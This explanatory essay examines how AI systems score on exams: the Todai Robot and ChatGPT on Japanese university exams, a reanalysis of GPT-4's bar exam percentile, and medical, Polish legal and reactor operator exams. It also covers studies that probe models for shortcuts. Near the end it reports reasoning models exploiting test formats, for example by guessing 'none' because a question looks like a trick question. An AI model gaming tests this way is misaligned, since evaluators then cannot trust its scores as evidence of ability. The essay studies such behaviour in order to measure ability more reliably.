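Arai's statement was a fair description of the project's own programs, which scored 95 out of 200 in written English in both 2014 and 2016. Arai and Matsuzaki had already found in 2013 that the errors were concentrated in questions that required careful reading, common sense and an understanding of the situation described. But the statement was about AI in general, and the scores came from programs that relied on parsing, search and word statistics, so they couldn't show how a different method would perform.

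Arai and Matsuzaki had a more general reason for doubt. They wrote that no theory had yet connected the meaning of ordinary language with representations that a computer can work with. This is a reason for doubt only if one assumes that a program cannot pass until someone finds such a theory. Davis and the winners of the Allen Institute's contest had assumed much the same about school science.

### Comparing pupils with a machine

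The robot beat more than half the candidates without understanding the exam, which raised the question of how well the candidates understood what they read. In *Reading Skill Test to Diagnose Basic Language Skills in Comparison to Machines*, Arai, Todo and colleagues (2017) tested 1,758 pupils from six public junior high schools in one city. Their questions used sentences from textbooks and dictionaries and covered six skills. Each pupil took three of the six parts and had four minutes for each.

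Kuwahara quotes one question that describes "Alex" as a name for both men and women, short for Alexandra for women and Alexander for men. Test-takers had to pick Alexandra's nickname from four options, and only 37.9% of junior high school pupils chose "Alex".

For each skill, Arai and colleagues reported the average share of correct answers and the share of pupils whose results were not significantly better than guessing.

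| Skill | Correct, grade 7 | Correct, grade 9 | Possibly guessing, grade 7 | Possibly guessing, grade 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding which words belong together | 61.3% | 70.3% | 37.6% | 18.8% |
| Finding what a pronoun or omitted word refers to | 61.1% | 73.9% | 36.5% | 11.0% |
| Recognizing the same meaning | 72.8% | 79.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Drawing an inference | 54.8% | 62.1% | 66.0% | 42.3% |
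| Matching a sentence to a picture | 27.8% | 38.4% | 52.2% | 25.5% |
| Applying a definition | 24.7% | 38.3% | 58.3% | 31.2% |

They concluded that more than half of the seventh graders failed at the last three skills. That conclusion is too strong, because a short test can't always tell a weak reader from one who guesses. Inference questions have three options. A pupil who gets four of six right has done twice as well as chance would predict, but a guesser would do at least that well 10% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard the pupil would count as possibly guessing. The low averages are still worrying, and the "Alex" question suggests that the problem is real.

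A machine took only one of the six parts, despite the paper's title. That part asked which words in a sentence belong together, and Arai and colleagues gave it to CaboCha, a program that analyzes the grammar of Japanese sentences and was trained on news articles. CaboCha got 66% right, between the averages for grades 8 and 9. Most of its mistakes were in sentences with several verb phrases, where only the meaning shows which phrase depends on which. Pupils also struggled with those questions, getting 54.9% right.

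Arai and colleagues wrote that they didn't test a machine on pictures or definitions because nobody had proposed a practical method for such questions. Arai nevertheless used the comparison to advise schools to teach reading. In Kuwahara's article, Arai predicted that AI would do half of all white-collar work by 2030, and that today's children would keep their jobs only if they understood meaning better than machines did. Teaching reading is good advice whatever machines can do, but as career planning it depended on machines staying poor readers.

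### English in 2019

After 2016, the English team used XLNet, a language model similar to Aristo's BERT, for its next system. Like the Aristo team, it trained its model further on English reading questions from Chinese schools. NII's *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam* reports 185 points out of 200 on the January 2019 Center Test, a deviation score of 64.1.

The largest gains came on questions that seemed to require a broad grasp of meaning. Sugiyama, Narimatsu and colleagues (2020), in *センター試験を対象とした高性能な英語ソルバーの実現*, compared the new system with the team's 2016 methods on five recent exam papers. On questions about opinions, charts, everyday documents, stories and essays, the old methods got 23 of 103 right, about what guessing would give, while the new system got 84. The new system answered all 25 essay questions correctly, compared with 9 for the old methods.

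Applied in a simple way, XLNet earned 154 of the 185 points. The other 31 came from techniques designed for particular question formats. In one format, the candidate has to find the sentence that doesn't belong in a paragraph. XLNet at first got 6 of 15 such questions right. The team then created 670,540 practice questions by inserting stray sentences into ordinary texts, and after training on them, the model got all 15 right. For pronunciation questions, the team used dictionaries.

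Researchers use the term "elicitation" for this kind of effort to bring out a system's full ability. A score of 6 out of 15 looked like a weakness in following an argument, but the same kind of model got full marks after suitable practice. A low score therefore shows only that the methods tried so far have not earned the marks. A high score shows that at least one method can earn them, whether or not it does so by understanding the text.

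The 185 points are also limited evidence of general ability in English, because the system used specially designed techniques. It didn't take the listening exam. It got only about two-thirds of the questions on charts right, and slightly fewer of those on leaflets and advertisements, which often required a calculation. It correctly answered two of the four questions that asked it to complete a conversation. Sugiyama and colleagues thought that these questions needed more common sense and more information from outside the text, which was a narrower limit than the one Arai had described three years earlier.

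### ChatGPT takes the Tokyo exam

No machine had gotten into the University of Tokyo by NII's 2021 deadline. LifePrompt, a Tokyo company that sells AI services and has an interest in good results, made the later attempts. According to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams*, LifePrompt gave the exam to GPT-4 in 2024, and the model missed the minimum passing score. OpenAI's o1 model passed in 2025. So Arai was probably right to doubt that the project would reach its goal on time, and the decision to stop was sensible even though the general claim about AI proved wrong.

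In 2026 LifePrompt tested ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, without access to search engines or websites, on the national multiple-choice test that has replaced the Center Test. It scored 97% in the subjects that applicants to one of the university's humanities programs usually take. *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reported that the figure had been 66% in 2024 and 91% in 2025.

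For the university's written exam, the company converted the questions into images and gave those to the model. Nobody had to describe the circuit diagrams in words or label the type of question. Teachers from Kawai Juku, a large chain of cram schools, graded the written answers. These were the totals, including the multiple-choice test:

| Track | ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking | Best successful applicant | Maximum |
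|---|---|---|---|
| Science (Natural Sciences III, for medicine) | 503 | 453 | 550 |
| Humanities (Humanities and Social Sciences III) | 452 | 434 | 550 |

Natural Sciences III is the hardest program to get into at the University of Tokyo. In the science mathematics exam, the ChatGPT model got all 120 points, up from 38 for the previous year's model, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026).

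The machine's scores aren't fully comparable with the best applicant's, because cram-school teachers graded the machine and the university's own examiners graded the people. The teachers also seem to have known they were grading a machine, since they remarked on how much its arguments had improved in a year. Lenient marking could account for some of the 18-point lead in the humanities, but it is less likely to explain the 50-point lead in science, where many answers are clearly right or wrong.

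Contamination is also unlikely. GMT8 Press's *Participating in the Japanese college entrance exam and achieving good results* (2026) mentions tests of the same model in January, before the university held its written exam, so the model could not have learned the questions in training.

ChatGPT's weak subject was world history, which had been the Todai Robot's best. It got only 25% of the points. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* reports that graders found its essays knowledgeable but weak in logical connections, and that some answers lost points for being too long.

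A score of 25% does not mean that the model failed completely, since students averaged 29% and 24% in world history on the mock written exams of 2015 and 2016. The comparison is rough, because those were different exams with different graders, and the students who get into the university presumably do better than average.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 80% in world history on the same exam in the same study, so concluding that AI can't connect historical facts into an argument would repeat the mistake of 2016.

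## Re-examined scores: bar and medical licensing exams

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later reproduced the multiple-choice score and agreed that it helped GPT-4 pass. But the top 10% ranking depended on comparing GPT-4 with an unusually weak group of test takers.

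### How GPT-4 took the bar exam

Many American states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes. It takes two days and has three parts:

| Part | Task | Time | Points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Exam | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 | 50% |
| Multistate Essay Exam | 6 essay questions | 3 hours | 120 | 30% |
| Multistate Performance Test | 2 practical tasks, such as writing a memo | 3 hours | 80 | 20% |

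States add the points from each part together, so a strong result in one part can make up for a weak one in another. Pass marks range from 260 to 273 out of 400, and most are 270 or lower.

Katz, Bommarito and two colleagues reported their tests of the model in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024). Two of the four were law professors, and the other two came from Casetext, a legal AI company. For the multiple-choice part, they used an official practice exam that anyone can buy. They ran each of several prompts and settings three times and averaged the results. GPT-4 got 75.7% right, compared with 68% for the average student. It did best on contracts (88%) and worst on civil procedure (61%).

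The researchers used the July 2022 questions for the written parts. They found that GPT-4 wrote more detailed answers when it saw one part of a question at a time, so they split the questions up and lightly reworded the parts into complete sentences. This helped the model somewhat, because a human candidate gets the whole question at once and has to organize the answer.

Katz and colleagues had expected the practical tasks to be harder than the essays. Each task comes with a file of documents and a small library of laws and cases, and the candidate must rely on these even where they contradict real law. GPT-4 mostly avoided bringing in outside law. It made some serious mistakes in the essays, such as miscalculating how to divide the assets of an invalid trust.

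Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practicing lawyer, agreed on marks out of six. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both written parts, and its total was

157 (multiple choice) + 84 (essays) + 56 (practical tasks) = 297

OpenAI reported 298 because its multiple-choice score was one point higher. The points for the written parts match a simple proportion, since 4.2/6 of 120 is 84 and 4.2/6 of 80 is 56. States instead adjust the written marks so that their average and spread are about the same as in the multiple-choice part. The value of a 4.2 in a real exam would therefore have depended on how well the other candidates wrote.

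OpenAI also searched GPT-4's training data for the test questions and found none. The company stood to benefit from that result, but Katz and colleagues could not have done the search without OpenAI's help.

### How 297 points became the 90th percentile

The NCBE doesn't publish percentiles for the whole exam. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it put the model's score at the 90th percentile on its website and in its technical report. In the report, OpenAI explained where most of its other percentiles came from, but not this one. In a footnote to a draft paper published the same month, Katz and colleagues also put the score near the 90th percentile, citing a chart "generally available online".

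In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) had reasons to doubt the model's reported score. GPT-4 had supposedly gained 80 percentile points over its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on the bar exam, but only 40 on the law school admission test and none on the writing section of the GRE, the graduate admission test. Half of the bar exam is writing, and GPT-4 had done poorly on other writing exams, scoring between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on Advanced Placement English literature, for example.

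The most likely source was a set of charts from Illinois, which used its own, similar exam until 2019. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people take the bar exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 people who took the exam in Illinois had taken it before. The median score on the February chart was about 264, compared with 282 on the July chart. On the July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

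July candidates also include repeaters, about 23% nationally, and they score 16 points lower on the multiple-choice part than people taking it for the first time. Martínez therefore estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time candidates. Nobody had published the distribution of their scores, so he had to reconstruct it:

1. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice part. States adjust the written marks to match, so he assumed the same average there and a total of 287.6.
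2. He assumed that scores follow a normal curve and worked out their spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. If z is the point on a standard normal curve below which the share of failing candidates lies, then

standard deviation = (pass mark − average) / z

3. GPT-4's 298 is 10.4 points above the average. Martínez's result implies a standard deviation of about 34, so GPT-4 was about 0.3 standard deviations above the average, at the 62nd percentile.

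To compare GPT-4 with new lawyers, he then removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. On these assumptions that is about 30% of first-time candidates, which gives

(62 − 30) / (100 − 30) ≈ 46%

Martínez's table gives 45%. (The paper's abstract says 48%, which doesn't match the table.) These are his estimates for each part of the exam:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
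|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Every row describes the same score of 298. The first row is a poor basis for saying that GPT-4 beat 90% of aspiring lawyers, since most of the test-takers in that row had already failed at least once. The last row comes closest to comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, but it still compares only exam scores, and candidates have little reason to study for more than a pass.

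The 15th-percentile estimate is probably somewhat too low, because Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on the written parts. Some of those people will have passed anyway because of a good multiple-choice score, and GPT-4 did better than they did on the writing. The 62nd-percentile estimate depends on assumptions about the shape and spread of the scores, so it could easily be off by a few points, but it is very unlikely that the true figure is as high as the 90th.

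### Checking the score itself

Martínez also reran the multiple-choice test 50 times and got an average of 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are, made no significant difference.

The prompt mattered much more. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the questions right when Martínez simply asked it to answer each one, and 79.5% when he used the best settings and added sample questions with worked answers. Those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time candidates on the multiple-choice part. That gap of 23 percentile points is larger than the 16 GPT-4 lost on the same part when Martínez compared it with first-time candidates instead of February ones. A model's percentile therefore depends on the prompt and settings as well as the comparison group, and the original test did not show the best GPT-4 could do.

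He could not check the written marks in the same way, and he found three problems with how Katz and colleagues had graded:

- They didn't use the official grading guidelines. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose examiners don't say what marks those answers received.
- The graders had no training in marking bar exams.
- They knew they were grading a machine. Official graders don't know whose work they are marking, and they first practice on 30 essays to make sure that they give similar marks for similar work.

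Katz and colleagues had shown some sample answers to other lawyers without saying where they came from, and those lawyers gave the same marks or higher ones. This is some protection against generous grading, but the other lawyers presumably had no official guidelines or training either. Small grading errors could change the percentiles a great deal. Martínez calculated that if GPT-4's written score were nine points too high, its percentile among first-time candidates on the written parts would fall from the 42nd to the 24th.

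The finding that GPT-4 passed is much more secure. It needed 113 of the 200 written points to reach a total score of 270, and it got 140. Under Katz and colleagues' conversion of marks to points, an average mark of 3.4 out of six would have been enough, so the graders would have had to be too generous by an average of 0.8 marks for GPT-4 to have deserved a fail. Martínez agreed that only wildly inaccurate grading could have turned a fail into a pass. He also considered GPT-4's improvement impressive compared with GPT-3.5, which he estimated had beaten only about 2% of first-time candidates.

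Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reports that Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism and called the 90th percentile conservative. They said their calculation left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have hurt students' learning. Neither point explains why February candidates were the right comparison group. They also promised to clear up misunderstandings in the final version of their paper, whose conclusion rests on the total score and the states' pass marks. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the criticism for *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, a spokesperson pointed to a line in the technical report about who ran the exam, which doesn't explain the percentile.

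GPT-4's pass supports a fairly broad claim about its knowledge of general American law. The day after the launch, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Illinois Tech, Katz's university, said the result proved AI could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". That goes well beyond the evidence, because only two of the exam's tasks resemble a lawyer's work, and the researchers had split those into smaller tasks.

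### Current models on the bar exam

Newer models do much better on the multiple-choice part. LawNext's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports results on the NCBE's 200-question practice exam, apparently the one that Katz and colleagues used:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Katz and colleagues' average) | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% |
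| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.0% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 93.5% |
| DescrybeLM | 100% |

The company that makes DescrybeLM, a system for legal work, ran the test. It acknowledged that the questions might have been in any of the systems' training data. That is a bigger problem than it was in 2023, because the practice exam has been on sale since 2021. Still, these models would score above the average student's 68% unless contamination had raised their scores a great deal.

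The best recent evidence about legal writing comes from law school finals. In spring 2025, professors at the University of Maryland gave their exams to OpenAI's o3 model and graded its answers on the same curve as their students'. It got grades from B to A+. A year later, GPT-5.5 got grades from B+ to A+ on eight exams, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The professors called this good but "far short of superhuman", and thought GPT-5.5 might have done slightly worse than o3. With so few exams, and with o3 already earning as high as an A+, the results could hardly have shown much improvement. They do make it likely that current models write better exam answers than the average law student.

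Comparisons with human candidates will soon need new data. NCBE (2026) announced that 10 jurisdictions had replaced the exam GPT-4 took with a new one in July 2026, and that the rest of the country would follow over the next two years. The comparison group also keeps changing under the old exam. The national average on the multiple-choice part fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026, so a model with the same score in both years would have ranked slightly higher against human candidates in the second.

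### Medical licensing exams

Doctors take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) in three steps. Step 1 covers the science behind medicine. Step 2 covers diagnosing and treating patients. Step 3, which doctors usually take after medical school, tests whether they are ready to work unsupervised. It includes simulated patients whom candidates treat on a computer. Nearly everything else in the exam is multiple choice. Step 2 used to include a day of examining actors who played patients, but the organizers suspended that part in 2020 and then abolished it. Candidates typically need about 60% of the answers right to pass, though the official pass marks are on a different scale.

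Reports that an AI system has "passed" a medical exam refer to several different sets of questions:

| System | Questions | Not tested | Result | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaoyi (2017) | China's official written exam for doctors | Practical skills | 456 of 600 | 360 |
| ChatGPT (2022–2023) | Official USMLE sample questions | Questions with images, simulated patients | Near the pass mark | About 60% |
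| Med-PaLM (2022) | USMLE-style practice questions | Images, simulated patients | About 67% | About 60% |
| Med-PaLM 2 (2023) | The same practice questions | Images, simulated patients | 86.5% | About 60% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Official USMLE practice material | Simulated patients; it could not see the images | More than 20 points above the pass mark | About 60% |

Xiaoyi, built by the Chinese company iFlytek and Tsinghua University, had the strongest claim to have passed an official exam because it answered that year's questions and the exam had a fixed pass mark. But Chinese doctors must also pass a practical exam, which a program could not take.

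ChatGPT's result was more borderline than the headlines suggested. Tiffany Kung and colleagues, who ran the test, found that ChatGPT scored higher when they left out questions it didn't clearly answer. When they counted those questions as wrong, as an examiner would, most of the scores were below 60%.

Google's two Med-PaLM systems answered questions from MedQA, a collection taken largely from exam-preparation material. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, describe such questions as "styled after" the USMLE. The 60% pass mark is only a rough guide for these questions, because examiners set pass marks for official exams, whose difficulty they control. Med-PaLM 2 scored so far above 60% that this hardly matters, but it does matter for a score of 67%.

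The GPT-4 test was stronger because Microsoft's researchers used material from the examiners. They included questions that came with images, although the version of GPT-4 they tested could read only text, and it still got most of them right. Either the text alone often contained enough information for a doctor to answer, or the model made good use of clues in the options. A score on questions with images therefore doesn't show that a system can read an X-ray. By 2025 the leading models were getting around 95% on such practice questions, so there was little difference between their scores. Other researchers had begun to alter the questions to check whether models were relying on shortcuts.

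A model can also average well above the pass mark and still fail an exam. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLMs' Performance*, gave two models 2,306 questions from China's licensing exam for pharmacists, leaving out those with tables or images. DeepSeek-R1 got 90.0% right and ChatGPT-4o got 76.1%. Candidates must score at least 60% on each of four exam papers. On the paper about the basic science of drugs, ChatGPT-4o got 60 of 120 questions right for 2017 and 68 of 119 for 2018, so it would have failed the exam in both years. DeepSeek-R1 would have passed every paper, at least on the questions it was given.

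Contamination is a serious concern in this study because both models may have been trained on some of the exam questions. Wang and colleagues found many of the questions in preparation books and public collections. They had chosen exams from 2017 to 2021 because they thought later questions were more likely to have circulated online, but older questions have had more time to spread.

### An official jury and an AI grader in Poland

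In Poland, AI systems took a legal exam under conditions close to those for human candidates, and the official examiners graded them. The exam selects members of the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Candidates must be qualified lawyers with at least five years of experience. They answer 50 multiple-choice questions, write a judgment on an invented case in two hours, and attend an interview.

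In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models for the first two parts in 2025, after the human candidates had finished. The researchers didn't know the questions in advance, kept to the time limits and submitted the models' first answers. Unlike the human candidates, the models could search laws and earlier decisions.

GPT-4.1 got 74% on the multiple-choice part, and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, got 70%. Claude 4 Sonnet got 40%, but only because it ran out of time after answering 30 of the 50 questions, 20 of them correctly. Limits on how quickly the researchers could send it requests caused the delay, so the 40% is a poor measure of its knowledge of law.

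The multiple-choice results also show how hard it is to prepare for a new exam using old ones. The researchers chose their most elaborate search system for the real exam because GPT-4.1 had scored 88.4% with it on questions from earlier years. On the real exam, GPT-4.1 scored 72% without search and only two points more with that system. It would have scored 84% with a simpler system that the researchers tried afterwards.

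To pass the written part, a candidate needs 50 of 100 points and must make no fundamental errors. All three models failed on both counts. Karp and colleagues also gave the judgments to another model, GPT-4o, together with the grading criteria and a correct legal analysis:

| Model | Official jury | GPT-4o as grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 |

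The largest disagreement was over the use of legal provisions. The jury gave each model 0 of 30 points because the models cited laws that didn't exist or didn't apply, or only repeated those in the case description. GPT-4o gave each model 28. It also barely distinguished Bielik's judgment, which the jury found incomprehensible in places, from the other two. The texts looked professional and impressed even the jury until it read them closely.

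GPT-4o's marks would have turned three clear failures into three good passes, so an AI grader's scores need checking against human graders' before anyone relies on them. The jury's marks are also open to question. As Karp and colleagues report its comments, the jury contradicted itself by criticizing Claude for naming one judge where the case required three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several where the case required one. The jury also presumably knew it was grading machines, and each model wrote only one judgment. These problems could explain a difference of a few points, but hardly one of more than 50.

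Karp and colleagues mention a similar pattern in Brazil, where models passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam but specialists found their written work incomplete or incoherent. In both countries, a multiple-choice result alone would have greatly overstated the models' ability. These models are all old now, and judging by the Maryland grades, newer ones seem to write much better legal answers. Those grades don't show how the newer models would do in front of the Polish jury.

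### Fourteen exams for reactor operators

Until the regulator ended it in 2022, American nuclear reactor operators took a 50-question multiple-choice exam on physics and engineering, with a pass mark of 80% and no rounding up. Hwang and colleagues gave 14 of these exams, from 2015 to 2021, to Gemma 4 31B, an open model small enough to run on one workstation. Power companies often can't send plant documents to an outside AI provider, so a model they could run themselves was a more realistic choice than the strongest one available.

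Without preparation, the model averaged 52% and passed none of the 14 exams. The researchers then trained it on 3,577 questions from the regulator's public collection, with explanations written by a stronger model, and let it search engineering handbooks. This version passed 8 exams and averaged 79.8%, with individual scores ranging from 68% to 88%.

If Hwang and colleagues had used only one exam, they could have reported either a comfortable pass or a clear failure. Much of that variation would be expected by chance. A system with an 80% chance of getting each question right would pass a 50-question exam about 58% of the time, or roughly eight times in 14. Hwang and colleagues concluded that their model came close to the standard but did not reliably meet it, and pointed out that nobody would call a person who passed 8 of 14 exams reliably qualified.

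The comparison with people is slightly unfair to the model. The regulator took 40 of the 50 questions on each exam directly from its public collection, so human candidates could study them in advance. The researchers removed those questions from the training data, but they left in the originals of some questions that the regulator had modified, which may have helped the model a little.

Before training, the model got 71% of the questions with diagrams right but only 47% of the others. After training, the best version got 68% of the diagram questions right and 83% of the others. Leaving out the diagram questions, as many of the medical studies did, would therefore have made the untrained model look worse and the trained one look better.

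To operate a reactor, candidates had to pass this exam, a written exam about their own plant, and an operating test. Hwang and colleagues limited their claims to general engineering knowledge. They were less careful about the bar exam. Two years after Martínez published his analysis, they still wrote that GPT-4 had passed at about the 90th percentile.

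## Experiments that look for shortcuts

A model may pass a licensing exam through knowledge of the subject, clues in the answer options, or questions memorized from its training data. Its score doesn't show which. Researchers try to separate these explanations by changing one thing about the test and giving it again. If they remove the question and the score stays well above chance, the model didn't need the question to get those marks. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the change may also have made the test harder for someone who knows the subject.

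### Removing the question

The idea of hiding part of a test comes from work on natural language inference, in which a program must decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers built several of the best-known collections of these tests by showing paid online workers a first sentence and asking them to write a second sentence of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple program to label the second sentences without the first ones, using only words and pairs of neighboring words. It was far more accurate than always giving the most common label.

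One example shows why this works. The first sentence describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. A worker wrote that there were at least three people on the dock, which follows, and that the woman was selling the sticks to support her family, which may or may not be true. Using a vague number and inventing a motive are quick ways to write such sentences, so the wording tends to reveal the label.

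Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tried the same thing on ten collections in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, their program did better than always giving the most common label, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019). Poliak and colleagues argued that researchers should publish such a score with every new collection, since a program that sees only one of the sentences can't be judging how the two are related.

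The equivalent for a multiple-choice exam is the answer-only test, which the Aristo team ran in 2019 by retraining its model on the options alone. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, found that newer language models don't need this retraining. They showed four models a few solved examples and then only the options from three benchmarks, including ARC and MMLU, a collection of questions on 57 subjects. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter.

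Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the experiment with 12 more recent models and 1,000 questions from each benchmark. These are some of the answer-only scores when the models could reason before answering (guessing would give about 25%):

| Model | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 52.9% | 49.2% |
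| GPT-4.1 | 51.8% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 44.4% | 38.9% |

The full GPT-5 model got 55.7% on ARC, or about 41% after correcting for guessing.

Other researchers looked for clues in the options by training a model to find them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model on the options from part of each test and then gave it the options from the rest:

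| Test | Chance | Answer-only score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro is meant to be a harder version of MMLU, with ten options per question instead of four. The extra options make a blind guess less likely to be right, but they gave the trained model more clues. GPT-4 Turbo had written many of the wrong options, and its writing apparently differs from that of the people who wrote the right ones. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found a similar problem in inference tests written by language models. Programs that had learned the giveaways in one model's sentences also did well on sentences from other models.

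TruthfulQA shows how hard it is to remove such clues. Two researchers found that a program could get high marks on the original version by picking the odd one out among the options. TruthfulQA's creators then released a version with only two options, so that neither could be the odd one out, but Chandak and colleagues' model still got 83%.

### Working out the missing question

A model can get a high answer-only score even when the options are well written. If three of the options are coal, oil and natural gas and the fourth is wind, the question is probably about renewable energy, and working that out takes some knowledge of the subject. A model that does so has done more or less what the examiner wanted, with less information than the examiner meant to give.

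To see how often this happens, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger asked LLaMA 2 to guess the missing question and then answer its own version. They looked at 43 cases on ARC in which the guessed question made sense with the options and the model chose the right one. The guess tested the same knowledge as the original question in 42% of these cases, but never did when the model chose a wrong option. Newer models seem much better at guessing the question. In the 2025 experiment, a model's guess at an ARC question matched the original 83% of the time when the model got the answer right, compared with 9% when it got the answer wrong.

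The guessing helped less than these percentages suggest, because a model that picks the right option for another reason will also tend to make up a question that fits it. The written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer. Balepur and colleagues checked for this by, for example, listing the right answer twice, and the models either mentioned the change or switched answers. They treat the reasoning as tentative evidence, which seems about right.

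The 2024 team also found support for this that doesn't rely on written reasoning. They trained T5, an older and smaller model, on ARC answer options alone, and it did barely better than always choosing the most common letter. The larger language models did better with only a few examples, so they were probably using what they knew about science and not just patterns in the wording. On HellaSwag, where the model has to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text, T5 got 72%. People wrote the right endings for that test and a program wrote the wrong ones, so the style alone reveals a lot about which ending is right.

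Some of the models' methods had little to do with the subject. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle" and chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. The engine was the correct answer, since the question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

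An answer-only score is most informative when compared with the normal score. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored much higher when they saw the question. On SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R did about as well without the question as with it when they had to answer immediately, so their normal scores in that setting are very weak evidence of graduate-level knowledge. The gap between the two scores widened when the same models could reason first.

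### Replacing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, the collection used to test Med-PaLM, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, a clinician then checked whether the new option was the only correct one, which left 68 questions.

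The idea is that someone who works out the diagnosis will notice that it is missing, while someone who picks the most familiar-looking option will pick a wrong one. PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* lists the six models, which all had to reason step by step. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that DeepSeek's model got 6 of the 68 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Meta's Llama 26. (These may be extra errors compared with the original questions, since other accounts say the worst model's accuracy fell by 38%, which is 26 out of 68.)

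So at least some of the models depended heavily on seeing the right answer in the list. But the results don't support the general conclusion that language models only match patterns, because the best model lost so little. The altered questions also require a candidate to be confident that every other option is wrong before choosing "none of the other answers", whereas on the original questions it's enough to see that one option is better than the rest.

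Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, provide some evidence that this matters. They tested 27 models on questions from 15 benchmarks, and in one version a "none" option replaced the right answer a quarter of the time. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose "none" only 58% of the time when it was correct, and 6% of the time when another option was correct.

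The "none" option can also be a clue. When Raman and colleagues hid the questions, the reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, chose "none" 56% of the time on average, compared with 30% for the other models. Some of them wrote that this was probably a trick question, and that "none" is often the answer to trick questions.

### From a raw score to a checked score

A study of software-testing exams used several smaller changes, so it shows how much each one can take off a score. Ul Haq and Cabot (2026), in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, gave 60 models 1,171 questions from 30 sample exams used to certify human testers. The pass mark is 65%. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash passed all 30 exams. (For GPT-5 this was the version from August 7, 2025.)

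The sample exams and their answers are available online, so the models might have memorized them. To check, Ul Haq and Cabot chose up to four questions per exam that each model had answered correctly, one from each difficulty level, and changed them in six ways. A certified tester confirmed that the meaning stayed the same. GPT-5 got 482 of the 515 changed questions right and Gemini got 471.

GPT-5 had originally answered 983 of the 1,171 questions correctly, or 83.9%. Each kind of change affected about 86 questions. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms, GPT-5 got 3 of the 86 wrong, so it kept 83/86 of its correct answers. If the same proportion held for the whole exam, its score would be

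83.9% × 83/86 ≈ 81.0%

The same calculation gives a rough score for each change:

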